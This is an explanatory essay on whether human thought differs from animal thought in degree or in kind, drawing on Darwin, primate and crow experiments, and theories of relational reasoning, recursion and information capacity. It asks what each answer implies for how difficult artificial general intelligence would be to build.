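# The gap between human and animal intelligence and the difficulty of building artificial general intelligence

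## The argument and the terms it uses

Charles Darwin wrote in *The Descent of Man* (1871) that the mental gap between people and the most advanced of the other animals, though great, is "certainly one of degree and not of kind". Two minds differ in degree if one has more of a capacity they share, and in kind if one has a capacity that the other lacks and would still lack if it had more of everything it already has. Biologists, psychologists and philosophers have argued over Darwin's claim ever since. In this century people who think about artificial intelligence have joined them, because the answer seems to bear on how hard it would be to build a machine that thinks as well as a person.

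Darwin opens the chapter that defends his claim, *Comparison of the Mental Powers of Man and the Lower Animals*, by granting that the difference is "enormous", and in his summary he calls it "immense". There he imagines an ape assessing its own abilities. It could plan a raid on a garden and use stones to fight or crack nuts, but it would admit that it could not shape a stone into a tool, let alone solve a mathematical problem. Darwin's claim is that the difference is continuous, which it can be however large it is. He went through memory, attention, curiosity, imitation and reason, and found at least the beginnings of each in other animals. His account of human descent needed this evidence because he thought nobody could believe that human powers had developed gradually if they had nothing in common with animal ones.

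### From Darwin's claim to a claim about machines

The argument that borrows his claim runs like this:

1. Human thought differs from animal thought in degree, not in kind.
2. If so, more of what makes an animal intelligent makes a human intelligent.
3. Engineers can build what makes an animal intelligent.
4. So artificial general intelligence is little harder to build than animal-level AI.

Richard Sutton holds a similar view. He is one of the founders of reinforcement learning, the branch of AI in which a program learns from trial, error and reward. In the interview *Richard Sutton* (2025), Dwarkesh Patel objected that no animal goes to the moon or makes semiconductors, and said that people who want to replicate intelligence should study whatever makes that possible. Sutton replied that anyone who understood a squirrel would be "almost all the way there" to understanding human intelligence,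 and he called language a "small veneer on the surface". He was talking about understanding minds, which is not quite the same as building them, and he set out no numbered premises, but he too thinks that most of the work lies in getting as far as the animal.

Line 4 compares the difficulty of building animal-level AI (*A*) with the difficulty of building AGI (*H*), both measured from scratch. The conclusion is that *H* − *A* is small relative to *A*, with no value given for *A* itself. To use invented numbers, if animal-level AI needs ten years of work, AGI might need eleven; if animal-level AI needs three centuries, AGI might need slightly more than three. Someone who accepts every line can therefore expect AGI soon or not for hundreds of years. Line 3 does not help to choose between these timelines, since it is only the claim that engineers can do something, with no estimate of how difficult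 it is.

In *Where The Falling Einstein Meets The Rising Mouse* (Slate Star Codex, 2017), the blogger Scott Alexander suggests that intelligence may be like a hydrogen bomb, which is very hard to invent but, once invented, can be made much bigger by adding hydrogen. He admits that the AI of the time was not like this, because making a better chess engine took a lot of work.

His admission points to a premise missing from the list. Even if a human mind is an animal mind with more of the same, the argument still needs the premise that adding the extra amount takes little effort compared with building the first amount. That depends on how large the extra amount is and how steeply the effort rises, and Darwin's claim establishes neither. Adding hydrogen to a bomb is easy, for example, but adding height to a tower gets harder because every new floor puts weight on the ones below. Conversely, if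 human thought does differ in kind, the missing ingredient might be one simple idea that is quick to program once somebody has had it.

### AGI, narrow AI and engineering difficulty

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is a machine that matches or exceeds people across nearly all cognitive tasks. In *A Definition of AGI*, Hendrycks and colleagues (2025) require the "cognitive versatility and proficiency of a well-educated adult" and propose measuring it with the test batteries that psychologists use on people. Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, describes AGI as a system that can do pretty much any cognitive task that humans can. *AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence* (2026) rejects both definitions as inconsistent because, it says, human cognition is not truly general. That is a fair objection to the word "general", but it does not weaken the argument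 from animals. None of the argument's four lines requires people to be universal problem-solvers, and AGI needs only the breadth and depth that people have.

Narrow AI is a system built for one task or a small family of tasks. The standard example is Deep Blue, the computer that beat the world chess champion Garry Kasparov but could not play checkers. The border between narrow and general is not sharp. *Is "general intelligence" a meaningful concept?*, a page on the website If Anyone Builds It, compares Deep Blue with AlphaGo, the program that mastered the board game Go. The algorithms behind AlphaGo could also play Atari video games and excellent chess, but they could not drive to the store for milk. *Defining AI Agents* (2026) presents generality as a scale, whose upper levels are success in several different domains, in the majority of human cognitive domains, and in all of them. AGI belongs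 at or near the top of this scale.

Engineering difficulty means how many new ideas, how much computing power and how much data people need to build a system. A larger copy of an existing design may need no new ideas but a prohibitive amount of computing power, while a clever idea may remove the need for most of the computing. A system could therefore be "little harder" to build in terms of new ideas but still need far more computing power.

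Similarity between two brains is also weak evidence about how hard it is to design either one, or to get from one to the other. Katja Grace, whose work on the pace of AI progress Slate Star Codex quotes at length, gives a similar warning about differences among people. Human brains are nearly identical, yet people vary a good deal in ability, and she suggests that harmful mutations may explain much of that variation. Breaking a random part will often make a machine worse, she points out, but that does not show that the machine was easy to design or that adding a random part would improve it. Her explanation does not apply to the gap between humans and animals, because a chimpanzee is not a broken human, but her caution about inferring ease of design from similarity still does.

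### Three senses of the gap

People who disagree about the size of the gap between humans and other animals are often measuring different things. The gap may be in achievements, in mental operations or in biology, and the chimpanzee is the best case for distinguishing the three.

Achievements are what a species has managed to do, and the gap they show between people and animals depends on which human society is compared. *If Anyone Builds It* notes that a peregrine falcon dives at 240 miles per hour and that people fly faster than that in aircraft they designed. Chimpanzees have built nothing that flies, so by this measure the gap is very wide. But only some human societies have built aircraft. The primatologist William McGrew finds the technological gap between chimpanzees and human societies that live by foraging "surprisingly narrow", and foragers are as human as aeronautical engineers.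 Pothos and Widdows (2025), in *Natural, Artificial, and Human Intelligences*, conclude from a survey of animal research that people and animals differ more in outcomes, most obviously science, than in some essential ingredient that animals lack. They make an exception for complex, written language.

Mental operations are what a mind does with information, such as remembering, comparing, and working out what causes what. The comparative psychologist Derek Penn, in the lecture slides *why are we so odd?*, cites a laboratory experiment in which chimpanzees had to get a reward past a trap. After 100 trials, one chimpanzee in seven had solved the task, and that one failed the control, a variant that tests whether the animal understands how the trap works or has only learned a habit. Chimpanzees are otherwise very good at fetching rewards with sticks. Penn, who has argued with Keith Holyoak and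 Daniel Povinelli that human thought differs in kind from that of other animals, takes the failure as a sign that chimpanzees lack something. He also quotes the primatologist Frans de Waal, who does not believe there is a mental gap between humans and apes.

A complete failure of this sort can come from a difference in degree rather than in kind. The entry on uniquely human cognition in the Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science (OECS) gives an example. To recognise the pattern ABAB, an animal has to hold at least four items in memory. An animal that can hold only three will never recognise it, however long the experimenter persists, but one with slightly more memory will. By the definitions above, this is a difference in degree, because more of what the animal already has would remove it. Darwin similarly suspected that self-consciousness and abstraction might be by-products of other highly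 advanced faculties. So even a long list of things that no ape can do does not by itself refute the first premise.

The genetic gap between humans and chimpanzees can look tiny, but its size depends on how differences are counted. *Differences between human and chimpanzee genomes and their implications in gene expression* reports that single-letter differences between the two species make up 1.23% of human DNA, and that stretches found in only one of the species make up roughly another 3%. *Complete sequencing of ape genomes* (2025) compared whole ape genomes and found that between 12.5% and 27.3% of an ape genome either failed to align or did not match one to one, partly because repetitive stretches of DNA are hard to line up.

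Chimpanzee DNA differs from human DNA by one letter in eighty, yet chimpanzees have never built an aircraft. Neither fact settles the argument's first premise, which is about mental operations. Inferring shared ways of thinking from shared DNA, or a unique human faculty from moon landings, requires a separate argument.

### One scale or many

People who talk about "animal-level AI" usually picture intelligence as a line. In the essay *My Childhood Role Model* (2008), Eliezer Yudkowsky, who has written about the risks of AI since the early 2000s, observed that in everyday life people put the village idiot at one end of this line and Einstein at the other. He drew a longer line, with the mouse, chimpanzee, village idiot and Einstein close together near the left and room on the right for minds more intelligent than any yet known. He based the spacing on differences in brain design. Einstein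 and the village idiot both have a prefrontal cortex, a hippocampus and a cerebellum, and differ by what he called "engine tweaks". When he showed the drawing at a conference in 2006, the cognitive scientist Douglas Hofstadter told him that Einstein should be far to the right.

In *Superintelligence* (2014), the philosopher Nick Bostrom used a similar ordering, in which machines start far below a human baseline of general intellectual ability, reach it and then surpass it. Chilson and Schwitzgebel (2026) quote the passage in *Artificial Intelligence as Strange Intelligence*.

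Yudkowsky wanted his line to show that the human range is short, so that a machine might cross it almost overnight. In Alexander's version, an AI that reaches mouse level in 2020 and chimpanzee level in 2030 might match an average person on 1 January 2040 and Einstein on 2 January. The argument from animals is easily confused with this one, but it depends on the distance from chimpanzee to person being short. Yudkowsky himself held that this distance is far longer in brain design than the one from village idiot to Einstein. His own claim also fits poorly with the record in chess, where Grace found that programs took about fifty years to get from beating the worst human players to beating the best.

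It is also unclear how to measure a stretch. Alexander tries the encephalization quotient, a rough index of brain size relative to body size, on which mice score 0.5, chimpanzees 2.5 and humans 7.5. The step from mouse to chimpanzee is larger as a ratio (fivefold, against threefold from chimpanzee to human), but the step from chimpanzee to human is larger as a difference (5 points against 2). Whether people are "nearly there" from the chimpanzee therefore depends on whether one compares ratios or differences, and the data do not determine which to use.

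Other critics reject the idea of a single scale of intelligence. The anthropologist Terrence Deacon remarked that nobody would rank dolphins, rabbits, moles, horses, bats and gibbons on a single scale of locomotion. *Reconsidering the evolution of brain, cognition, and behavior in birds and mammals* quotes him with some sympathy, but notes that speed and endurance are still measurable, and that researchers can likewise try to measure particular mental abilities. Chilson and Schwitzgebel generalize the objection. They take intelligence to be the capacity to achieve goals in environments by using information, and there are a great many goals and environments. To get a single number, someone has to list the tasks, weight them and add up the results, and another equally sensible list will produce a very different number. For example, some animals can sense electrical fields in water and people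 cannot, and it is hard to say how much that should lower the human score.

Some evidence does support treating intelligence as a single scale. People who do well on one mental test tend to do well on others, and a single statistical factor typically accounts for 40 to 60% of the variation in their scores. Krakauer (2026), in *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI*, ran the same kind of analysis on language models, which are neural networks trained to predict text. On four tests of knowledge, mathematics and programming, one factor accounted for 92% of the variation among eight models from March 2023 to March 2024. Among four models from September 2024 onwards, when developers had begun to build systems that reason at length before answering, the share fell to 64%. The samples are tiny, and Krakauer treats the results as provisional. He also notes that developers train their models on overlapping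 text and tune them to known tests, which would make the scores correlate regardless of how the models work internally. The factor also only ranks language models against one another, so it can't be used to place a mouse on the same scale.

The critics seem right about comparisons between very different minds, and this somewhat weakens the argument from animals. If there is no single scale of intelligence, "animal-level" is not a point on it, and a machine can beat every chess player alive while failing at things a mouse does all day. But the second premise requires only that animals and people share an ingredient, of which people have more. Sutton's squirrel example assumes that what a squirrel uses to learn about its world is most of what a person uses, which does not require ranking squirrels against chess programs. Animal-level AI then means a machine with the abilities of a particular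 animal, and anyone who uses the argument should say which animal they mean.

### The reply from narrow machines

Some people answer the whole discussion by saying that it matters less than it seems. Their counter-argument has three premises:

1. Narrow systems already beat people at many tasks.
2. They do so without human-like insight, that is, without grasping why a solution works in the way that people sometimes do.
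3. How dangerous a system is depends on what it can do, not on how it thinks.

It follows that a machine could be dangerous without thinking as people do, and perhaps well before anyone builds AGI.

The argument from animals is about how much more work AGI would take than animal-level AI, whereas the counter-argument is about danger and has no premise about animals or the difficulty of building anything. A person can accept both, or neither. If human thought depends on an ingredient that no engineer knows how to make, AGI may be very far away, but the narrow systems that already exist are just as dangerous. The counter-argument does rule out the reassuring idea that machines must be harmless as long as they lack whatever makes human minds special.

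This argument has its own weakness. Deep Blue beat the best chess player in the world but was not dangerous. The conclusion matters only if machines outperform people at tasks that can do harm, and it is an open question how many of those tasks a system can cover while remaining narrow. Bostrom accepted that bats beat people at sonar and calculators beat them at arithmetic, but he thought that some profound issues arise only with machines that have "enough general intelligence to substitute for humans across the board".

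## The case that human thought differs in kind

Penn, Holyoak and Povinelli (2008), in *Darwin’s mistake*, make the most detailed case against the first premise of the argument from animals. They accept that the human mind evolved in the ordinary way and that animals have considerable mental abilities. Scrub jays, for example, remember what food they hid, where, when, and which other birds were watching. But in their view animals reason only about relations they can perceive, such as which of two objects is bigger or which of two neighbours usually wins a fight. People can also notice that one relation resembles another. A pre-school child understands that a bird has the same relation to its nest as a dog has to its doghouse, even though a nest looks nothing like a doghouse.

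Comparing relations in this way is called relational reasoning. Penn and colleagues argue that no other living species does it systematically, and that language, map-reading, explaining events by invisible causes such as gravity, and understanding other people's beliefs all depend on it. They don't claim it is enough for any of these. Language, for instance, also needs its own biological mechanisms.

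### What a symbol system does

Their standard of comparison comes from computing. In the 1970s Allen Newell and Herbert Simon, two founders of AI research, proposed that intelligence requires a "physical symbol system". Such a system stores information as separate tokens, combines them into structures, and applies rules to those structures regardless of what the tokens stand for.

Take the sentence "John loves Mary". A symbol system records a relation, *loves*, with two roles, the lover and the beloved, and puts a name in each. If the names change places, the relation and its roles stay as they were, and any rule about lovers now applies to Mary. The system can also reason about relations in general. If *R* is a transitive relation, such as "taller than" or "north of", then

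*R*(*a*, *b*) and *R*(*b*, *c*) together imply *R*(*a*, *c*),

and a person who grasps this can draw the conclusion without knowing what *R*, *a*, *b* and *c* are.

Penn and colleagues think the human brain comes close to behaving like a machine of this type, though it is not literally one, and that animal brains fall well short. An animal that can represent "A dominates B" can probably also represent "B dominates A", so its thoughts have some structure. But it seems to group things by their features and not by their roles. The researchers say there is no evidence that any animal understands how being someone's grandmother relates to being someone's mother.

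They also describe the human advantage as a difference in the degree to which brains approximate a symbol system. The psychologist Edward Wasserman, in a commentary printed with the paper, asked whether they could claim a difference of both degree and kind. They replied that a difference of degree in the underlying machinery produces different kinds of reasoning in behaviour. That reply leaves open whether more of the same machinery would turn an animal mind into a human one. Elsewhere in the paper they commit more clearly to a difference in kind, doubting that a bigger brain, more flexible neurons or greater processing capacity could have produced relational reasoning by itself.

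### The matching task

Much of the dispute is about one experiment, relational match-to-sample. On each trial the subject sees a sample pair of items and then chooses between two other pairs, so guessing is right half the time. If the sample is two identical shapes, AA, the correct choice is another identical pair, BB, and the wrong one is CD. If the sample is two different shapes, EF, the correct choice is GH and the wrong one is JJ. The correct pair never contains a shape from the sample, so the subject can't succeed by looking for a familiar one.

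Chimpanzees can do this, though training matters. Thompson, Oden and Boysen (1997), in *Language-naive chimpanzees (Pan troglodytes) judge relations between relations*, found that chimpanzees without language training did as well as Sarah, a chimpanzee who had years of it. Of the five chimpanzees tested, the four that had been trained with arbitrary tokens standing for abstract relations passed, and the other failed. Christie and Gentner (2014) note that chimpanzees with such training have needed as few as 32 trials.

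A few other primates have passed the task without symbols. Penn and colleagues cite an experiment in which three orangutans and a gorilla passed. Joël Fagot and Roger Thompson gave the task to 29 baboons. The Association for Psychological Science's *Monkeys Might Be More Logical Than We Think* describes how the baboons touched a pair of shapes on a screen and then saw two new pairs take its place. *Generalized Relational Matching by Guinea Baboons (Papio papio) in Two-by-Two-Item Analogy Problems* reports that six of the 29 learned the task. Five of the six then matched new shapes, even when the wrong pair contained a shape from the sample, and the baboons could still do the task a year later. In *Same/Different Concept Learning by Capuchin Monkeys in Matching-to-Sample Tasks*, only one capuchin, Roberta, succeeded.

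Crows produced the most surprising result. Smirnova, Zorina and colleagues (2015), in *Crows Spontaneously Exhibit Analogical Reasoning*, first taught two hooded crows to match single cards by colour and shape, and groups of items by number. In the relational test that followed, the experimenter slid a tray towards the bird with the sample card in the middle and a covered cup on each side. Each cover showed a pair of shapes. The crow had two or three seconds to look before the tray came within reach, then uncovered one cup. A screen hid the experimenter so the bird could not read the answer from a person's posture.

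Each session had 48 trials. On 36, one cover repeated the sample's colour, shape or size, and the crow found mealworms only if it chose that cover. On the other 12, only the relation matched and both covers hid mealworms, so the crow could not learn the relational rule from its rewards. The two birds still chose the relational match on 78% of these trials in the first sessions, close to their 73% on the easier trials. Over eight sessions with each type of material, one crow scored 73% on size, 74% on shape and 61% on colour, and the other scored 76%, 77% and 72%.

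Smirnova and colleagues point out that the crows had already been trained in matching, which they think taught the birds a general concept of sameness. Their later review, *How do crows and parrots come to spontaneously perceive relations-between-relations?*, also suggests that success may depend on the details of that training.

### Could perceptual similarity be enough?

In 2008, Penn and colleagues knew of the ape results, and of baboons and pigeons that had passed with larger displays. They argued that none of these animals needed relational reasoning, because an animal can pass more easily by judging how varied a display looks and picking the choice that looks about equally varied.

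Researchers measure this variety by entropy, a quantity from information theory:

*H* = −Σ *pᵢ* log₂ *pᵢ*

Here *pᵢ* is the fraction of items in the display that are of type *i*. Sixteen identical pictures have an entropy of 0, while sixteen different pictures have an entropy of 4, since each makes up one sixteenth of the display and log₂ 16 is 4. A pair has an entropy of 0 if the items match and 1 if they differ.

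Fagot, Wasserman and Young had already tested this explanation in *Discriminating the relation between relations* (2001). They taught two baboons and two people to match displays of sixteen pictures, then cut the sample display to two pictures. If the baboons were judging variety, "same" samples should have been no harder than before, because their entropy was still 0. "Different" samples should have become much harder, because their entropy had dropped from 4 to 1, which is closer to 0 than to 4. As predicted, the baboons did as well as before on "same" trials and fell to chance on "different" ones, while the change hardly affected the people.

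That is good evidence about those two baboons, but weaker evidence about animals that pass with pairs from the start, as the chimpanzees and crows did. Dedre Gentner and Stella Christie argued in their commentary that variety can explain success with large displays but not with pairs. The reply was that a pair of different items has an entropy of 1 and a pair of identical items has an entropy of 0, so an animal sensitive enough to that difference could use entropy even with pairs.

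The reply is correct, but if entropy can explain every possible success on the task, then no success on it can count against the view that only humans reason about relations. The crows' scores are compatible with both accounts, and Smirnova and colleagues say it would be premature to conclude that crows process the pairs as people do. A person's success on this test alone would not show relational reasoning either. The results do establish that a few animals can respond to a property of a whole pair, whatever shapes it contains, and that crows can do so without any reward for it.

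Penn and colleagues therefore give more weight to how animals perform when variety cannot help them. In one experiment, baboons that had learned to judge whether two objects looked the same then had to judge whether two objects belonged to the same category, food or not food. They needed an average of 14,576 further trials to reach 80% correct on new pairs. If the baboons had a general idea of sameness, one would expect them to apply it to the new task much sooner.

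In 1981, the trainers of a chimpanzee named Sarah reported that she could complete analogies, some about shapes and some about how objects are used, such as "padlock is to key as tin can is to can opener". Twenty years later, researchers re-examined the shape problems and found that she had been counting changes. She treated a change of colour and shape as equivalent to a change of size and filling because each was two changes, although a person would see them as different. Nobody has repeated the result for analogies about use, with Sarah or any other animal.

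Chimpanzees also do poorly with scale models. Seven chimpanzees watched an experimenter hide a miniature can of soda in a model of their enclosure and then looked for the real can. Six did better than chance when the hiding places looked different from one another. Only two did better than chance when the hiding places looked alike and could be told apart only by position. Even those two might have learned the four positions one by one, since the experimenters never moved the hiding places.

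### Objections from the commentaries

Roger Thompson and Timothy Flemming asked, in their commentary, why monkeys find the relational matching task so hard if judging variety is enough. Rhesus monkeys can learn to touch one symbol when two items match and another when they differ, and they can make same–different judgements about pairs as reliably as about sets of six. Yet monkeys with these skills failed the relational matching task over thousands of trials. Penn and colleagues answered that the task may need more processing capacity or greater sensitivity to small differences in variety. Both explanations are reasonable, but they had no evidence for either, and the monkeys' failure remains a problem for their account. It suggests that comparing two judgements takes some ability beyond those needed to make each one, and that chimpanzees have this ability to some degree.

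Michael Tetzlaff and the philosopher Peter Carruthers doubted that one ability lies behind everything distinctive about human thought. They argued that working out what someone believes means inferring a hidden cause of behaviour, which has nothing to do with comparing relations. They proposed that people instead have many special learning mechanisms, such as one for other minds, one for physical objects and one for language. Penn, Holyoak and Povinelli replied that it would be remarkable luck for one species to evolve all of these separately in a few million years while no other species evolved any. They also cited experiments in which children's relational reasoning goes together with their understanding of other people's beliefs. The argument from luck is weaker than it sounds, because mechanisms that evolve one after another can build on each other. However, Tetzlaff and Carruthers did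 not show that the mechanisms are separate.

Wasserman's main complaint concerned upbringing. A newborn baby shows no sign of relational reasoning, yet nobody concludes that it will never have any, and perhaps a pigeon could also go further given years of the right experience. Penn and colleagues pointed to animals that had been taught intensively. Louis Herman's dolphins, for example, learned one gesture for "do this together" and another for "make something up". When two dolphins saw both gestures in a row, they performed the same improvised trick side by side. Penn and colleagues called this more sophisticated than anything they knew of in another nonhuman animal, but noted that such animals remain far from an ordinary child. Gentner and Christie gave children's experience a larger role. They thought that language and an inborn talent for relations strengthen each other, and that much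 of the gap opens as a child grows up. Penn and colleagues agreed about the feedback but held that only humans are born able to benefit from it.

Some later evidence goes against the strong claim. In *Chimpanzees rationally revise their beliefs* (2025), Hanna Schleihauf and colleagues let chimpanzees choose between two containers after a clue about which one held food, then gave them another clue. The chimpanzees tended to change their minds when the new evidence was stronger than the old, and they also took account of information that undermined an earlier clue. They seem to have been evaluating how evidence relates to a conclusion. This falls short of the systematic, role-by-role reasoning that *Darwin's mistake* describes, but it is hard to reconcile with that paper's claim that there is "compelling evidence of an absence" of all such abilities in animals.

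### Recursion

Others have proposed a much smaller difference in kind. Marc Hauser, Noam Chomsky and Tecumseh Fitch suggested in 2002 that the only uniquely human part of the language faculty is recursion, the ability to put a phrase inside another phrase of the same type. "The mouse escaped" becomes "the mouse that the cat chased escaped", and there is no grammatical limit on how many times this can be repeated. According to Penn and colleagues, the three thought the conceptual abilities that language connects to differ from those of animals only in quantity.

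In *Why Only Us* (2016), Robert Berwick and Chomsky reduce recursion to one operation, Merge, which takes two items *X* and *Y* and forms the set {*X*, *Y*}. Because Merge can take its own results as input, it can combine *saw* with {*the*, *cat*} to form {*saw*, {*the*, *cat*}}, and so on without end. They argue that Merge has no partial form, so it probably arose in a single step, through a small genetic change in one individual.

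Bart de Boer and colleagues (2020) challenge the single-mutation hypothesis on grounds of probability. In *Evolutionary dynamics do not motivate a single-mutant theory of human language*, they modelled how often mutations with benefits of different sizes arise and spread. A mutation with a very large benefit is more likely to spread once it exists, but it is so much less likely to arise that several mutations of moderate benefit are more probable overall. Also, even if a linguist describes an operation as all-or-nothing, the brain machinery behind it, such as memory for unfinished phrases, may have improved gradually.

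There is also some evidence that animals can produce nested sequences. In *Recursive sequence generation in crows* (2022), two carrion crows saw four brackets scattered over a touchscreen and earned a reward for pecking them in a nested order, such as { ( ) }. Random pecking would give the right order about 4% of the time. After learning two such lists, the crows saw a new one made from the inner pairs of both, and any four pecks earned a reward. They produced nested orders far more often than chance, and continued to do so with longer lists and deeper nesting. However, the brackets themselves were familiar, so a criticism that Penn and colleagues made of a starling experiment in 2008 also applies to the crows. The starlings had learned some patterns of song but had not shown that they could apply them to a new vocabulary.

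Researchers have also looked for compositionality, a simpler ability than recursion, in which two meaningful signs combine into a meaning that depends on both. Mélissa Berthet, Martin Surbeck and Simon Townsend recorded wild bonobos for *Extensive compositionality in the bonobo* (2025) and found four types of call combination whose meaning came from the meanings of the parts. In three of them, one call seemed to modify the other, much as an adjective modifies a noun. The combinations were all pairs of calls and showed no sign of nesting.

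The results for baboons conflict. *Evidence for compositionality in baboons (Papio papio)* (2022) reported that baboons can combine signs. It used four white crosses as a sign for "not", so that a picture with crosses around it meant any of the other objects in the set. Reboul, Claidière and colleagues (2025), in *Testing semantic compositionality in baboons (Papio papio) through relearning and generalization*, trained baboons to match by shape or by colour, depending on a symbol. In three experiments, the baboons failed to apply the rule to combinations they had not memorised. In a fourth, they relearned new material better if the rule stayed the same. They may have learned something about the rule without being able to use it freely, which would roughly fit the argument of *Darwin's mistake*.

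### A sense of geometry

A third candidate comes from Mathias Sablé-Meyer, Stanislas Dehaene and colleagues, in *Sensitivity to geometric shape regularity in humans and baboons* (2021). In each trial, participants had to find the odd one out among six four-sided figures, five of them the same shape at different sizes and angles and one with a corner out of place. People found it easily when the five were squares or rectangles and made more mistakes as the shapes became less regular. Kindergarten children, French adults, and Himba adults in Namibia with little or no schooling all showed this pattern. Baboons learned to find odd ones out, but regularity did not help them.

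The researchers also compared their subjects with computer models. A neural network trained to recognise images predicted the baboons' mistakes quite well. They needed a model that listed properties such as right angles, parallel sides and equal lengths to predict the humans' mistakes. They concluded that people encode shapes in a sort of mental language that baboons lack.

Four years later, Philipp Schmidbauer, Madita Hahn and Andreas Nieder gave two carrion crows a similar task in *Crows recognize geometric regularity* (2025). Unlike the baboons, the crows found the odd figure more easily when the other shapes were more regular. This is the main objection to the claim that geometry is a human speciality. The crows might detect right angles by eye, without any mental language, but then people might do the same, and the human results would no longer be evidence of a unique ability.

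The crows' successes show that the experiments that seemed to isolate a uniquely human ingredient have not yet done so. They do not show a smooth slope from animals up to people, as Darwin's view might lead one to expect, because crows and humans last shared an ancestor more than 300 million years ago and baboons are far closer relatives of ours. The strongest evidence for a difference in kind is still how much people do with relations, in so many different areas and with so little training. But a very large difference in degree would produce the same evidence, and one such account is that people can simply hold and process more information at once.

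### Does "in kind" mean "hard"?

Each of the three proposals names something that may be unique to humans among animals but is easy for a machine. If Penn and colleagues are right, animals lack an ingredient that engineers have had for decades. Newell and Simon took their idea of a symbol system from the computer, and an ordinary database can distinguish "John loves Mary" from "Mary loves John". Recursion has been a standard feature of programming languages since around 1960. Checking a four-sided figure for right angles and parallel sides takes a few lines of code.

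These operations are hard to combine with what animals already do well, such as recognising things in a messy world and generalising from experience. Holyoak and John Hummel tried in the 1990s with LISA, a program that links a role to whatever fills it by making the two sets of artificial neurons fire at the same moment. Penn and colleagues present LISA as proof that a brain-like network can do relational reasoning, and also as a sign of how hard this is. Tetzlaff and Carruthers point out that LISA starts from sentences whose meaning somebody has already put into a form it can use, so it performs the supposedly human operations without the abilities that animals have.

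So the argument from animals could have a false first premise and still reach a true conclusion. If engineers had a machine with all the abilities of a chimpanzee, adding a symbol system might take little further work, even though improving those abilities alone would never have produced one. A later result also suggests that the conclusion could be true. In 2023 Holyoak, with Taylor Webb and Hongjing Lu, reported that a language model matched or beat college students on most of a set of analogy problems, although nobody had built a symbol system into it.

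The physicist David Deutsch takes a more extreme version of this position in his essay "Creative Blocks" (2012). He believes that people differ in kind from every other animal and from every program written so far, because people can create new explanations. He is also sure that AGI is possible, since the laws of physics allow a computer to simulate any physical process, including those in a brain. He says we lack a philosophical understanding of how explanations are created, and that faster computers will not help without it. Humans and chimpanzees differ very little in their DNA, and he argues that whatever gives people this ability must lie in that small difference. He therefore finds it plausible that a single idea separates us from AGI, though it would have to be one of the best ideas anyone has ever had.

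His point about DNA does roughly limit how much genetic information could account for the difference between human and chimpanzee thought. The human genome has about three billion letters, and some 37 million single-letter differences separate it from the chimpanzee's. At two bits per letter, that is about nine megabytes, less than many phone apps. Stretches of DNA found in only one of the species would add to this, but most of the differences probably have nothing to do with thinking. However, these are changes to a genome that already builds an ape. A short correction to a long program can be useless to someone who doesn't have the program, and nobody knows how to write a program that thinks like a chimpanzee.

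A short idea can also take a long time to find. There are 2¹⁰⁰, or about 10³⁰, possible programs that are 100 bits long, roughly the length of a dozen typed characters. A computer that tried a billion of them every second would take about 40 trillion years to try them all. People do not search blindly, but they too can miss a short idea for a very long time. Natural selection can be explained in a paragraph without mathematics, yet farmers had been breeding animals for thousands of years before Darwin and Alfred Russel Wallace presented it in 1858. If the creation of explanations depends on an idea like that, someone could find it next year or in several centuries, and the fact that it is only one idea does not make either date more likely.

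The difficulty of building AGI depends less on whether human thought differs in kind than on how many ingredients are missing and whether anyone can say what they are. If Tetzlaff and Carruthers are right, engineers may have to reproduce a collection of human learning mechanisms, which could be a lot of work even if each one is simple. If Penn and colleagues are right, there is one central ingredient, and engineers have a fair description of it. Deutsch also proposes a single ingredient but can't say how it works, so forecasts deserve the least trust if he is right. Anyone who expects AGI to be far off because human thought is special needs to say what makes it special and why that would be difficult to build.

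## The case that human thought differs only in degree

Cantlon and Piantadosi (2024), in *Uniquely human intelligence arose from expanded information capacity*, argue that human thought is distinguished by greater information capacity, which is how much information a mind can store and pass between its parts in a given time. They think human evolution doubled this capacity through genetic changes that increased it throughout the brain, and that grammar, tool-making, mathematics and everything else distinctive about people followed.

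They call the rival theories "silver bullets" because in each one a single ability, such as relational reasoning or recursion, made the rest possible. They object that an inborn talent for grammar would do little for someone making a stone axe, and that researchers tend to choose the ability they study. The many separate mechanisms that Tetzlaff and Carruthers proposed would avoid this problem, but such a theory can absorb any new finding by adding another mechanism. A general increase in capacity would help with everything at once.

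Cantlon and Piantadosi draw three predictions from their theory:

1. Animals should have some success at every task that supposedly only people can do.
2. People should beat other animals even at simple tests of learning and memory.
3. A small increase in capacity should sometimes produce a new ability.

### Partial success in animals

Animals tend to manage the short version of a task and fail the long one. Some chimpanzees and capuchin monkeys learned by watching others to open puzzle boxes that took one or two steps, but only three- and four-year-old children learned to open a box that took three. Chimpanzees use about 20 kinds of tool, yet animals in the wild rarely use one tool to make another.

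The most detailed comparison is of a child and a bonobo who both learned to communicate with a keyboard of symbols. Over nine months, the child's average utterance grew from 1.91 to 3.19 morphemes (the smallest meaningful parts of words), while the bonobo's stayed at 1.15. The bonobo understood much more than he produced. He could tell "Put some water in the coke" from "Put some coke in the water", which requires a grasp of word order. But he had trouble with sentences such as "Give the peas and the sweet potatoes to Kelly", which have no harder grammar but one more thing to remember.

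Partial success alone is weak evidence for the theory, because Penn, Holyoak and Povinelli also expect animals to do fairly well on many of these tasks by relying on what they can perceive. If an animal fails completely, Cantlon and Piantadosi can reply that its capacity was too small. The bonobo's failures are more informative because they depended on the number of items and not the type of grammar, but he was only one animal.

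Cantlon and Piantadosi also cite the crows that pecked brackets in nested order. In *Sequences and animal intelligence*, Lind and Jon-And (2025) favour a simpler explanation from Rey and Fagot. The last two brackets in each list always had a box drawn around them and the first never did, so a crow could have learned to leave boxed brackets until later, and then to follow each bracket with the one that had come next in training.

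### Learning and memory

In the odd-one-out task, an animal sees three wooden objects on a board and finds food if it tips over the one that differs from the other two. Chimpanzees reached 90% accuracy after 2,208 trials and monkeys after 3,508. Children aged three to five needed 203 trials, and six-year-olds needed 96. Cats and raccoons were still guessing after 4,800.

Evolution is unlikely to have prepared children for wooden blocks in particular, so Cantlon and Piantadosi take these figures as a sign that children learn faster in general. But some of the difference may come from upbringing. A four-year-old has played plenty of games in which an adult has a rule in mind, while a chimpanzee must first discover that there is a rule to find. The differences between species are also very uneven, since monkeys needed about 1.6 times as many trials as chimpanzees, while chimpanzees needed about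 11 times as many as the younger children.

Tests of memory also suggest a difference in degree. People can learn more than 2,500 pictures in about five hours. On a comparable task, baboons took three to five years to learn between 3,500 and 5,000 pictures, and pigeons took 700 sessions to learn 1,000. Memory for a recently seen item fades about three times faster in pigeons than in monkeys, and about three times faster in monkeys than in people. When baboons had to repeat a series of locations on a screen, they did reliably better than chance only with three or four locations, while people managed six.

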